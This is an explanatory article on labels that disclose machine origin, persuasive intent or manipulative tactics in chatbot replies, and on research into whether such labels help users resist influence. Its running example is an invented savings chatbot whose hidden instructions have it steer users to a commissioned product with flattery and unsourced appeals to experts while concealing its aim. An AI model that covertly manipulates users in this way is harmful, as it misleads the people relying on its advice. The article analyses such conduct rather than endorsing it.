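# Labels on chatbot replies that disclose machine origin or persuasive intent, and whether they help users recognise influence

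## What provenance, intent and tactic labels are

A disclosure label on a chatbot reply is a notice or hidden mark that gives the user, or the user's software, a fact about the reply that its wording leaves out. A provenance label marks the text as machine-generated or the conversation partner as a machine. An intent label discloses that whoever set up the chatbot wants it to change the user's opinion or choice. A full intent label also names the direction of that change and the party it serves. A tactic label identifies a manipulative technique in a single reply, or in a phrase within it, such as flattery or a false claim to expertise.

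Regulators and researchers are interested in such labels because chatbots can change people's minds. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Among those who saw no label, a conversation of two to six turns raised support for the policy by an average of 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Since August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, a requirement that covers only provenance.

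### One recommendation, labelled three ways

Suppose someone asks the chatbot in a budgeting app where to keep £5,000 for a year. The chatbot replies: "You've obviously been careful with your money. Most savers like you pick the Harbour Fixed Saver, which pays 4 per cent for twelve months, and our experts rate it the safest choice this year." Harbour, an invented bank, pays the app a commission on every new account. The company behind the app is the deployer, meaning it set up the chatbot. It has instructed the chatbot to steer people towards Harbour in the system prompt, a set of instructions to the model that users normally never see.

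A user who sees only the unlabelled reply learns the product's name, rate and term, and that the chatbot recommends it, but not that there is a commission. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief on AI agents, treats this as a general problem: users expect an agent to work for them, but its developer's interests may differ from theirs.

The words "AI-generated" above the reply are a provenance label, from which the user learns that software wrote the text. Chatbot users usually know this already. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants whom they had been talking to, 98 to 99 per cent of each group, including the one that had seen no label, answered that it was an AI chatbot. The same label might be more informative above an email or a product review, since a person could easily have written either.

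An intent label on the reply might read: "This assistant has instructions to recommend Harbour accounts. Harbour pays us when you open one." The user then knows that the advice has a purpose, and whose purpose it is. The user still doesn't know whether 4 per cent is a good rate, and Harbour may well have the best account on the market. Intent labels vary a good deal in how much they disclose. The one in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, the method it would use and the order to conceal its goal. The single word "Sponsored" discloses much less. On its own, it leaves the reader to work out that someone paid and that the payment may have shaped the advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an experiment with a chatbot that sold books, paired the word with a warning.

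A tactic label marks individual phrases in a reply. "Most savers like you" might carry the note "appeal to what others do, no figures given", and "our experts" the note "claim of authority, no source". These notes show the user which phrases give little reason to accept the recommendation, and that the rate and the term are the parts to check, but they don't disclose the commission. A reply can have an accurate tactic label even if its recommendation is excellent, and an accurate intent label even if it contains no tricks.

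### Who attaches a label, and where it sits

The model can label its own replies by stating that it is an AI and that it has instructions to recommend a product. It can report these instructions because the system prompt is part of its input, but the same prompt can forbid the disclosure. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study had instructions to hide its persuasive goal, and one version of the bookselling chatbot had similar instructions. The model also can't disclose a commission that the prompt doesn't mention.

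Deployers are the best-informed source for an intent label because they wrote the instructions and signed the contracts, but they also have the most to lose from a frank label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a statement of purpose depends on what the deployer chooses to report and can mislead. They argue that such statements should be binding and open to audit.

An independent monitor is a separate program, perhaps a second AI model, that reads the conversation and comments on it. It usually has access only to the text, so it is unlikely to discover who pays whom, but it is well placed to produce tactic labels, such as a flag on an unsupported appeal to experts. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests an interface that shows disclosures of this kind while a user takes advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim.

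The most familiar way to present a label is as a visible notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a card before the conversation and kept a banner on the screen during it. *The Human-or-Machine Matter* (2023), an essay on when people should be able to tell machines from humans, sets out the same two options, a single announcement in advance or a constant signal like the "recording in progress" indicator in a conference call. The essay also raises the questions of whether the signal should be text, an icon or speech, and when software should be able to request it through a programming interface.

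A label can also be a tag inside the text, made of visible symbols or of characters that a screen does not display. A third option is to store the label in metadata, which is information kept alongside the content. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, describes one such scheme. When Anthropic's model Claude produces an image file of a supported type, the file carries a small, cryptographically signed note recording Claude's involvement. The note follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing programs also use, so any software that supports the standard can read it.

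A watermark is a pattern in the word choices of a text, with nothing added to the text or stored beside it. A language model writes one word at a time, and at many points several words would do equally well. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, both "overcast" and "grey" fit. Ordinarily a random number determines which word the model uses. Anthropic has adopted a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, in which a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone who holds the key can check how well the words match the choices the key would have produced, and work out how likely it is that Claude helped write the text.

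Watermarking works better on a long essay than on a savings tip. Anthropic acknowledges that detection works poorly on short samples and that factual passages offer few places for a watermark, because often only one word is right. The Harbour reply is two sentences long, and its name, rate and term allow no alternatives. Even a perfect detector would show only that Claude was probably involved at some point, not whether it wrote the passage or heavily edited it. The watermark holds no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation, and it would not disclose the commission.

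### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion here means any attempt to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or choices, including by giving good reasons. Manipulation is persuasion that hides its purpose or exploits weaknesses in judgment instead of offering reasons the person can assess. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They define AI output as rationally persuasive when it is likely to change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative when it is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

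If the savings chatbot falsely told a nervous customer that their present bank was about to collapse, it would clearly be manipulating them, because the claim is untrue and works by fear. A fitness coach, the example that El-Sayed and colleagues use, is harder to classify. To get a client to exercise more, the coach cites well-established health benefits and, in the same session, shames the client about their body. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between giving good evidence and manipulating is "hard to sustain in practice" and use the word persuasion for both. A tactic label that warns about the shaming remark would fit, but a warning on the coach's whole message would also cast doubt on sound medical evidence.

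The same paper separates harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. Someone can reason well from true but incomplete information and still do damage, as when good arguments persuade a person to give a child a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic to. No tactic label would appear, since the arguments contain no trick. The paper also gives the example of calorie counting, where the same encouragement can bring one user to a healthy weight and push an underweight user to a dangerous one.

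Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert, and the answer affects what an intent label can do. El-Sayed and colleagues report that many accounts treat covertness as an important part of manipulation, though the philosopher Michael Klenk has offered counterexamples. If influence is manipulative because it is concealed, an honest and conspicuous intent label stops it from being manipulative, and the chatbot becomes an open advocate. But if it is manipulative because it exploits a bias, flattery remains manipulative however candid the label, and the user still needs to be told where the flattery is. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition fits the second view better, because exploiting a bias is enough to satisfy it whether or not anyone hides the aim.

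In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) define AI persuasion as any case in which an AI system changes its users' beliefs, and they deliberately don't require that anyone intended the change. Their example is the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google didn't want to convince anyone of that, so there would have been no intent to label, but a tactic label might have marked LaMDA's claims to have feelings.

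### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A claim that a label "works" can refer to at least four different things, and studies measure them with different questions.

Seeing the label means that the user noticed it and can recall it. Researchers usually ask users afterwards, but memory is unreliable. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, 29.5 per cent of the people who were shown no label remembered one. A high recall figure should therefore be compared with the figure for people who were shown no label.

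Recognition means noticing an attempt at influence and identifying it correctly. Many studies examine it through persuasion knowledge, a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them and of how. Others ask more directly, as *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* did when it asked buyers whether they had detected any bias. Only 17.9 per cent of those the chatbot had actively nudged towards sponsored books said they had. Seeing a label does not guarantee recognition. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 97.8 per cent of the people who saw the AI label recalled it correctly, but those who saw it had no more persuasion knowledge than those who saw no label.

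Recognition also requires more than suspicion. A user who decides the whole Harbour reply is a sales pitch, and so disbelieves its accurate interest rate, is wary but hasn't identified anything specific. Asking users generally whether a conversation felt manipulative cannot distinguish this user from one who noticed that the reply cites "our experts" without a source.

Resistance means that the attempt moves the person less. Researchers usually measure it by attitude shift, the change in a person's stated view from before the conversation to after it, and compare people with and without the label. In a shop, the measure can be a choice, such as whether the buyer takes the sponsored book. Resistance and recognition can each occur without the other. Someone may see what a salesman is doing and buy anyway because the offer is good. Someone who discounts everything a chatbot produces may resist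 a manipulative reply without noticing what was wrong with it. More resistance is not always better, since a saver who turns down the best rate on the market because of a label loses money.

Trust in the chatbot is the user's opinion of the chatbot itself, not of the topic under discussion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured it as warmth on a 0-to-100 "feeling thermometer", while *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* asked about the agent's intentions, ethics and reliability. A label may make people trust a chatbot less even though they still accept its argument, so attitude change has to be measured separately.

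### How the proposals developed

The idea that machines should identify themselves is older than current chatbots. In *Turing's Red Flag*, Walsh (2015) proposed a law requiring autonomous systems to be designed so that people are unlikely to mistake them for anything else, and to identify themselves at the start of any interaction. The name refers to Alan Turing, whose test has a machine try to pass for a human, and to the British Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of a motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh granted that the 1865 act restricted vehicles more than safety required, which benefited the railways, and defended only the idea that people deserve a warning while a technology is new.

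Most of Walsh's examples involved self-driving cars and online poker, but two came close to today's chatbots. When Walsh asked Apple's assistant Siri whether it was a computer, it replied, "I can neither confirm nor deny my current existential status." Walsh thought few adults would be fooled by this and worried more about young children and people with dementia. The other example was computer-written text, such as the company earnings reports that the Associated Press had begun to automate. Walsh was unsure which of these texts should be identified as computer-written, since readers might care a good deal who wrote a match report but not who compiled a table of share prices.

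Walsh also allowed for exceptions, since a machine that passes for human might make better interactive fiction or, more controversially, a better companion for an elderly person. Walsh added that society might repeal the law once AI systems became the norm. The near-unanimous answers in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's unlabelled group suggest that people have already largely adjusted to AI in chatbots they knowingly open and type into.

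By 2023, concern had shifted from people mistaking machines for humans to machines influencing people. Burtell and Woodside considered clear identification of AI agents as one response to AI persuasion, alongside prohibition, truthful AI and legal remedies. Model providers could build tools to detect their own output, or embed a hidden signature in it so that software could flag it automatically. They expected identification to solve only part of the problem, because people may still find an AI persuasive when they know what it is. They also described something close to a tactic label, an AI system trained to spot deceptive or false language from another AI and notify the reader.

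*The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) describes conversational influence as a feedback loop like a thermostat's. The system tries to influence the user, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics and tries again, with a sponsor's or state's objective as the set temperature. The paper locates the danger in this adjustment, which a printed advertisement cannot make. It argues that regulators should consider banning platforms from "closing the loop" around users for persuasive purposes, for example by forbidding them to track emotional reactions through voice or facial expression. The paper proposes no label, but Rosenberg's opinion article *Like it or not, AI is learning how to influence you* does. It argues that an agent that aims to sell a car, win a vote or get a patient to press a doctor for a new medication should have to state that objective up front, which would be a full intent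 label in the form of a notice.

El-Sayed and colleagues supplied much of the vocabulary that a tactic label would need. Their catalogue groups dozens of features, including flattery, false authority, pressure to conform, fearmongering, gaslighting and the selective use of facts, under six mechanisms. Nearly all the mitigations they discuss are for developers, who can test models for persuasive ability, instruct them to avoid manipulation, train them against it or filter their output. Jigsaw, a Google unit, had already built classifiers to detect fearmongering, scapegoating and language that sets one group against another. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest using such classifiers to filter replies or train models, but do not propose showing the results to users. Using the classifiers to label tactics would be a small technical change, but readers would then have to judge a passage that a filter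 would have removed.

Nearly all proposals for marks that software can read concern origin. In 2023 the writer Alistair Croll suggested in *Wired* that AI should have its own character set. Every letter on a computer has a code in Unicode, the international standard for text, and Croll wanted a second set of letters that looked the same but had different codes, so that any device could reveal which passages a machine had written. The plan met scepticism in *ROT-LLM?* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, mainly because a trivial program could swap the letters back. Croll replied there that the scheme was an identifier, not a means of enforcement, and that stripping the marks would take a deliberate act, which a school or a court could then investigate. ilpfoundry's *A Unique Unicode Approach to Large Language Model Output Encoding* proposes a version with a separate character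 set for text that an AI has only translated.

One commenter on the blog compared Croll's plan to an old joke, which is the closest thing in this history to a machine-readable intent flag. *The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003), dated 1 April, specified a single bit in each packet of internet data to show whether the packet had evil intent. Computers were to assume that a packet without the flag was harmless. The joke is that an attacker has no reason to set the bit. A deployer with something to hide likewise has no reason to label its intent, and that is the practical case for the audits that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend.

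In 2025 Stephen Casper proposed two invisible Unicode characters, one to refuse the use of a text for AI training and one to mark text as AI-generated. Kučera, Pournader and colleagues (2025) advised no action in *Recommendations to UTC #185 (October 2025) on Script Proposals*. They thought such information belonged in higher-level markup, warned that control characters can break text search and display, and noted that Unicode had already abandoned several similar devices. Constable and Hadley (2026) explain in *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text* that the C2PA standard instead converts provenance data into a string of variation selectors, 256 invisible characters meant to choose between forms of the preceding character. The string survives copying and pasting, but the two Unicode specialists object that it breaks Unicode's rules for those characters.

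A draft at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, takes the opposite approach and marks off the metadata with visible symbols. Its format can hold any payload, so a deployer could in principle include a statement of persuasive purpose, but the uses it lists are signatures, provenance records and markers for AI-generated content. Intent labels have mostly remained proposals for notices that a person reads. This may be partly because a model provider's software can automatically record that a machine produced a text, whereas the purpose behind the Harbour recommendation is contained in a system prompt and a commission agreement, and someone at the company has to write it down.

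## Why a label might help, and why it might not

The usual case for labelling chatbot replies depends on four claims. Users don't know that a chatbot is trying to influence them, a label lets them know, knowing makes them examine the reply more closely, and close examination reduces influence they wouldn't want. If any of these is false for a given user, the label won't protect them. Most of the evidence comes from research on advertising and from older laboratory studies of speeches and written messages. Psychologists have been testing warnings about persuasion since the early 1960s.

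### What the user already knows

A label doesn't help someone who already knows what it discloses. In *This Post Is Sponsored*, Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa (2017) showed 409 participants in the Netherlands a Facebook feed containing an advertisement in which the footballer David Beckham drinks from a cup with the logo of Illy, a coffee brand. Either Beckham or Illy had posted it, with or without the word "Sponsored" under the name. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the post was advertising. The label raised the average for Beckham's post from 4.98 to 6.07, but made no significant difference to Illy's, which averaged 6.07 without the label and 6.13 with it. People expect a coffee company to advertise, but a footballer might post about a coffee because he likes it.

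These averages leave out participants who overlooked the label. Of the 225 who were shown a labelled post, 133 did not recognise the label when the researchers showed it to them afterwards. Including them lowers the average for labelled posts to about 5.65, compared with about 5.52 for unlabelled ones. The people who noticed the label may also have been more alert to advertising to begin with, though a statistical check by Boerman and colleagues found no sign of this.

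The same reasoning applies to the savings chatbot that recommends a Harbour account for a commission. Suppose a user is 98 per cent sure of talking to a machine and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden sales motive. The 98 per cent figure is assumed but plausible, since nearly everyone who saw no label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study still said they had been talking to a chatbot. In information theory, a message carries more information the less the recipient expected it: if they gave it a probability *p*, it carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. For this user, the words "AI-generated" carry about 0.03 bits, while a statement that Harbour pays for the recommendation carries about 2.3, roughly eighty times as much.

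Bits measure how surprising a label is, but its usefulness depends on how much it changes the user's decision. Suppose the user thinks an unpaid recommendation has an 80 per cent chance of naming the best account and a paid one only 30 per cent. With no label, they see a 20 per cent chance that the recommendation is paid, so their confidence in Harbour is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 70 per cent. The intent label cuts it to 30 per cent, probably enough to send them to a comparison site. Now suppose the same user would trust a human adviser ten percentage points more than a machine. The provenance label rules out a human adviser, but the user gave that only a 2 per cent chance, so their confidence falls by 0.2 percentage points.

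Different starting beliefs can reverse the result. Someone using a chatbot on Harbour's website may already be 95 per cent sure that it will promote Harbour. An intent label would then carry only 0.07 bits, far less than a provenance label on an email that a person could easily have written. The calculation assumes that the user notices and believes the label, and it ignores any effect on unlabelled replies, which users may come to trust more.

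### From knowing to resisting

The persuasion knowledge model is the most influential account of what people do with such information. Friestad and Wright (1994) proposed it in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* to explain how consumers cope with advertising and selling. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes persuasion knowledge as consumers' familiarity with common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve. People build up this knowledge over their lives and use it to judge both the product and the seller when they recognise an attempt to persuade them.

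Recognising an attempt to persuade can change how the same words come across, an effect that Friestad and Wright called a change of meaning. "Our experts rate it the safest choice" sounds like information until the reader learns that the seller earns a commission, and then it sounds like a sales technique. People find it harder to apply what they know about persuasion when they are busy or when the seller hides the motive well. An intent label should help with a hidden motive, but it can do little for a busy reader.

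*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled the results of 61 papers on labels for paid material in films, blogs, social media and elsewhere. On average, disclosure increased recognition of the advertising, understanding of its purpose and resistance to it. It also lowered people's opinion of the brand and made the content seem less credible. Recognising that something was an advertisement made people more likely to remember the brand but did not change their opinion of it. Their opinion did change when they understood that the advertisement aimed to influence them. If the same is true of chatbots, naming the type of content will affect users' opinions less than disclosing its purpose.

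Persuasion knowledge doesn't always make people more resistant. In *Beyond Skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson (2017) found that thinking about persuasion can lead consumers to rate a seller and its product more highly when the seller uses a credible tactic. A chatbot that quotes an exact rate and links to the bank's terms might reassure a saver who knows that salespeople often use vague superlatives.

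Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of psychological reactance predicts a less selective kind of resistance. People value their freedom to hold an opinion. Being told that someone intends to change it threatens that freedom, and they restore it by rejecting the message. They can do this without thinking about the topic or even knowing what it is. If intent labels worked mainly through reactance, users would reject good advice as readily as bad.

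### Warnings before a persuasive message

In laboratory studies, the closest equivalent to an intent label is forewarning, in which people learn that a persuasive message is coming before they receive it. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined the results of forewarning studies. They expressed each effect as *d*, the difference between the average attitudes of warned and unwarned people divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual attitudes vary. In the table, a negative *d* means that the warning made people more resistant to the message, and a positive *d* means that it moved them towards the message.

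| When researchers measured attitudes | Average effect of the warning (*d*) | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| After the warning, before the message | +0.37 | 20 |
| After the message | −0.38 | 17 |
| After the message, on topics with immediate personal consequences | −0.92 | 6 |
| After the message, on topics without them | −0.01 | 6 |
| After the message, with a distracting task between warning and message | +0.20 (not significant) | 3 |

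A *d* of −0.38 means that the average warned person was less persuaded than about 65 per cent of the unwarned. The result was fairly consistent, with 16 of the 17 studies finding some resistance. However, warned people were still persuaded to some extent. In seven studies that included a group with neither warning nor message, people who received both ended up closer to the message's position than that group did, by a *d* of 0.21.

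Before the message arrived, warnings had the opposite effect, and people moved towards the position they were about to hear. The shift was large when they expected an expert (0.71) and absent when they expected someone like themselves (−0.04). Wood and Quinn adopt McGuire and Millman's explanation that people who expect to lose an argument agree in advance to avoid feeling gullible. The shift disappeared if the researchers cancelled the message, and there was no general sign of it once the message had arrived. The shift could still matter for a chatbot if a notice led users to expect expert persuasion and they made up their minds before the conversation started.

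Personal relevance made the largest difference. In several experiments, students learned about a proposed university rule, such as a compulsory final examination, that would take effect either at once or years later. Warnings produced strong resistance when the rule would affect the students themselves and almost none when it wouldn't. Someone deciding where to put their own £5,000 is like the students who would be affected, while someone idly discussing a distant policy with a chatbot is closer to those who wouldn't.

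The distraction studies suggest that warnings work by making people think. A few minutes of unrelated puzzles after the warning removed its effect. Extra time by itself didn't reliably help, but in three studies on topics that mattered to the participants, a delay of two to ten minutes increased resistance (−0.34), presumably because they used the time to prepare objections. A card that a user dismisses before filling in a registration form could fail in the same way as a warning followed by puzzles. A banner that stays beside the conversation may be less vulnerable. Wood and Quinn suggest that a warning could announce the appeal and also urge people to think carefully about the issue.

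These results count somewhat against reactance. A warning that mentions an intent to persuade should threaten a person's freedom more than one that gives only the topic and the speaker's position, but the two produced nearly equal resistance (−0.45 and −0.42). Distraction also shouldn't weaken reactance, which requires no thought about the topic. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent label didn't significantly increase anger either. Wood and Quinn don't reject the theory, because few of the original experiments measured whether people felt their freedom was threatened.

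The studies date from the 1960s to the 1990s and tested a single message, usually delivered within minutes of the warning. Every message in the main analysis also opposed what participants already believed, whereas a user asking for savings advice often has no view to defend.

### Whether people resist the right things

A useful label would make people resist bad arguments more than good ones. Forewarning research gives little reason to expect this. Wood and Quinn attribute the resistance to biased thinking, in which warned people look for reasons to keep their existing opinion. The strength of a message's arguments did not significantly change how much the warning reduced persuasion. A saver who wrongly believes that all fixed-term accounts are risky might hold that belief more firmly after seeing an intent label.

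Isaac and Grayson's result is more encouraging, because it shows that people can use their knowledge of persuasion to decide what to trust as well as what to doubt. A tactic label might encourage this by marking the unsupported phrase but not the interest rate. A general warning leaves the user to work out which parts of the reply deserve suspicion.

Closer scrutiny can also lead to worse choices. El-Sayed and colleagues cite work by Li and Hsee, who found that advising people to "be rational" may steer them away from the option that would benefit them most. Many people take rationality to mean ignoring their feelings, even when those feelings are relevant. For example, a label that marked every emotional phrase in a conversation about moving a parent into care could lead the user to see their affection for the parent as a mistake.

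Emotional tactics may also work on people who know exactly what is happening. El-Sayed and colleagues draw on a distinction by the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby. Some influence bypasses reason by operating outside a person's awareness. Other influence counters reason by arousing an emotion or desire that the person is conscious of and that conflicts with their considered judgment. A label can reveal the first kind, but there is less to reveal about the second, because a customer who is frightened that their bank will collapse already knows that they are frightened. Knowing this may not remove the fear, just as two lines in an optical illusion can still look unequal after someone has measured them.

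A label may still help if it changes what people do, even when it doesn't change how they feel. A frightened saver who sees the note "alarming claim, no source" may stay frightened but wait a day, or ring the bank. Opinion scales may miss this kind of effect. In a 1986 experiment by Fukada, included in Wood and Quinn's data, people who received both a warning and a message designed to arouse fear were 0.85 standard deviations closer to the message's position than people who received neither. This was the largest such difference among the seven studies with that comparison, although each group had only 31 people.

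### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Disclosure can also change what the adviser does. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each guesser received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jars more closely. Some advisers were paid more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Advisers paid more for high guesses suggested higher values when the guesser would be told about this incentive than when it stayed secret. Guessers who were told discounted the advice, but too little, and they earned less than guessers who had a biased adviser and didn't know it.

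The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or because they feel that a warning has given them permission to be biased. Later work by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that the person receiving the advice may also feel pressure to follow it, despite trusting it less, because refusing would look like an accusation of dishonesty.

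The pressure to be polite is probably weaker with a chatbot, at least for someone reading savings advice alone, though it could persist with a companion chatbot the user has grown fond of. Exaggeration is a more serious concern. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ruled it out by design, since their chatbot's server never received information about which label a participant had seen. A company selling savings accounts would know about its own label, and could rewrite the system prompt to push harder, or try several versions and keep whichever sold the most accounts with the label in place. The chatbot's advice would then offset the label's effect, much as the human advisers' exaggeration did, even if nobody at the company felt the label gave them permission to mislead.

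In the advertising studies that Eisend and colleagues pooled, disclosure lowered opinions of the brand on average, so there was no such backfire. But experiments of this type usually show everyone the same advertisement, so they can't measure how advertisers would respond to a labelling rule. An audit that checks only whether the label is accurate would also miss this response. To detect it, the auditor would need to compare the chatbot's instructions from before and after the label appeared.

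### Whether a truthful label ends manipulation

Some arguments for labels don't depend on how much the labels reduce persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, citing the philosopher Robert Noggle among others, hold that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is hidden. On this view, a truthful intent label corrects the wrong even if the user still follows the chatbot's recommendation.

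A stronger claim is that labelled influence can't be manipulation at all, because manipulation has to be covert. A 2019 definition by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, supports this claim. It says that manipulating someone means intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide.

The argument depends on what has to be disclosed. An intent label on the Harbour reply discloses who is paying and what they want, but not that "most savers like you" works by making users uncomfortable about being different. Because the way the reply exploits this weakness remains hidden, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition could still apply. Disclosing both the aim and the tactic would take an intent label and a tactic label.

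A label also ends concealment only for people who notice and understand it. More than half of the participants who saw Boerman and colleagues' "Sponsored" label didn't recognise it later. If covertness depends on what the user knows, the same labelled reply may manipulate one reader and not another. A deployer might respond that anyone could have read the label, which is a reasonable defence if the label is prominent and in plain language, but a weak one if it is a grey word in small type.

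Open manipulation is a problem for the definition. Someone who says "After everything I've done for you" to get a lift to the airport hides neither the request nor the attempt to cause guilt, yet many people would call this manipulative. Blumenthal-Barby's category of influence that counters reason allows for such cases, and so does one of Noggle's accounts of why manipulation is wrong. On that account, as El-Sayed and colleagues report it, manipulation fails to respect a person's autonomy because it breaks the norms of rational discourse and doesn't engage their critical thinking. Adding a label would not stop a message from being a guilt trip. Noggle adds that other moral considerations can outweigh the wrong of manipulation, as they might if guilt persuaded someone to see a doctor.

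A label can let users consent to a tactic even if the tactic stays manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues note that many people willingly submit to persuasion from weight-loss programmes and educational coaches. Someone who reads that a chatbot will use guilt and praise to keep them off cigarettes, and signs up anyway, has agreed to those tactics, unlike someone who never knew about them.

### Blocking a reply instead of labelling it

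If software can tell that a reply is manipulative, it could remove the reply or have the model rewrite it. Labelling leaves the user to deal with a reply that the provider has already identified as harmful. El-Sayed and colleagues, who mostly propose measures for developers, argue for precaution partly because people have too many conversations with AI systems for anyone to review. Blocking a reply that invents a bank collapse to frighten a customer is clearly better than labelling it.

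The choice is harder when the software is unsure whether a reply is manipulative. Suppose a good reply is worth one unit to the user, a manipulative one does one unit of harm, and a label prevents half of that harm but loses a fifth of the value of good replies by putting some users off them. If *p* is the probability that a reply is manipulative, the expected loss is *p* if the software leaves the reply alone, 1 − *p* if it blocks it, and 0.5*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) if it labels it. Labelling has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between about 29 and 62 per cent. Leaving the reply alone is best below that range, and blocking it is best above.

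Higher stakes shift the range downwards. If a manipulative reply does ten times as much harm, as bad medical advice might, labelling is best only when the chance that a reply is manipulative is between about 4 and 14 per cent. Above that, the reply should be blocked. If labels prevent no harm, they are never the best choice. These figures are invented, but they show that the case for tactic labels depends on how much harm labels prevent and how much good advice they spoil, both of which experiments can measure.

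Labels are also possible in some cases where blocking is not. A browser extension that monitors a shop's chatbot can comment on a reply but may have no authority to change it. If a campaign's chatbot argues honestly for a policy, there is nothing to block, but voters may still want to know who is behind it. In the Harbour reply, a filter could remove the flattery and the unsupported appeal to experts. That would leave a sober recommendation with an accurate rate and term, but the user would still not know about the commission.

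## Experiments with labels saying that a machine wrote the text

In *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed before the conversation that it was a machine, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7 per cent.

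Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it sold well when customers took it for a person. Disclosure had a smaller negative effect when it came later in the call or when the customer had experience of AI.

A label on today's chatbots would probably not have anything like this effect. The disclosure surprised customers because they expected a person on the telephone, but people who open a chatbot app already know what it is. Few customers in 2019 had used a chatbot that could answer an unexpected question, and the weaker effect among experienced customers suggests that unfamiliarity was part of the problem. The calls were also unsolicited, so a customer could cut one short and hear fewer reasons to buy, whereas a saver who asks a chatbot where to keep £5,000 wants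 to read the answer. An AI system that rings strangers today might still lose sales by identifying itself.

The 80 per cent fall is also unusually large for a realistic experiment. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers' responses to AI, with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded less favourably to AI by about a fifth of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.21), and the effects were smaller in more realistic studies.

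### One message under three labels

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label changes how much a written argument persuades people. In July 2024 they showed each of 1,601 Americans a message of about 100 words arguing for one of four claims: that geoengineering is too risky, that importing drugs endangers safety, that colleges should pay their athletes, or that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They chose subjects that people rarely discuss so that participants would be open to persuasion.

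One group was told that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", another that it came from a human policy expert, and a third was told nothing about its author. Participants rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message. An earlier version of the paper (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) gives the averages for each group.

| Label on the message | Rise in support (points) | Perceived accuracy (0–100) | Willingness to share (0–100) | Participants who accepted the label |
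|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.5 | 43.9 | 94.6% |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 | 64.8 | 45.7 | 89.3% |
| None | 9.35 | 63.9 | 45.6 | – |

None of the differences in support, accuracy or sharing was statistically significant. After adjustment for participants' starting views, support was 0.11 points higher with the AI label than with no label (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). This interval is compatible with the label reducing the message's effect by up to about a fifth, but not by half.

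The comparison between the AI and human expert labels is less settled. Messages labelled as AI were 1.04 points less persuasive than those labelled as a human expert's. The gap grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance, when the researchers excluded people who hadn't accepted their label. Older participants were also less persuaded by the "AI" message than by the "human" one. But a labelling law would mark only AI text, so Gallegos and colleagues regard the unlabelled group as the right comparison.

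The figures probably overstate acceptance, because they include anyone who said they hadn't wondered about the author until the researchers asked. Even so, the label must have given many participants new information. In the unlabelled group, only 31 per cent thought an AI had written the message, while 39 per cent thought a person had and the rest were unsure.

The result is harder to apply to ordinary labels because the word "expert" may have offset some distrust of machines. The style of the messages matters too. Each cited two sources and quoted a specialist, and Gallegos and colleagues suggest that such factual arguments persuade people whoever wrote them. A label might weaken a message more if the message relied on a personal story, since a machine has no personal experiences.

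### Chatbots presented as people

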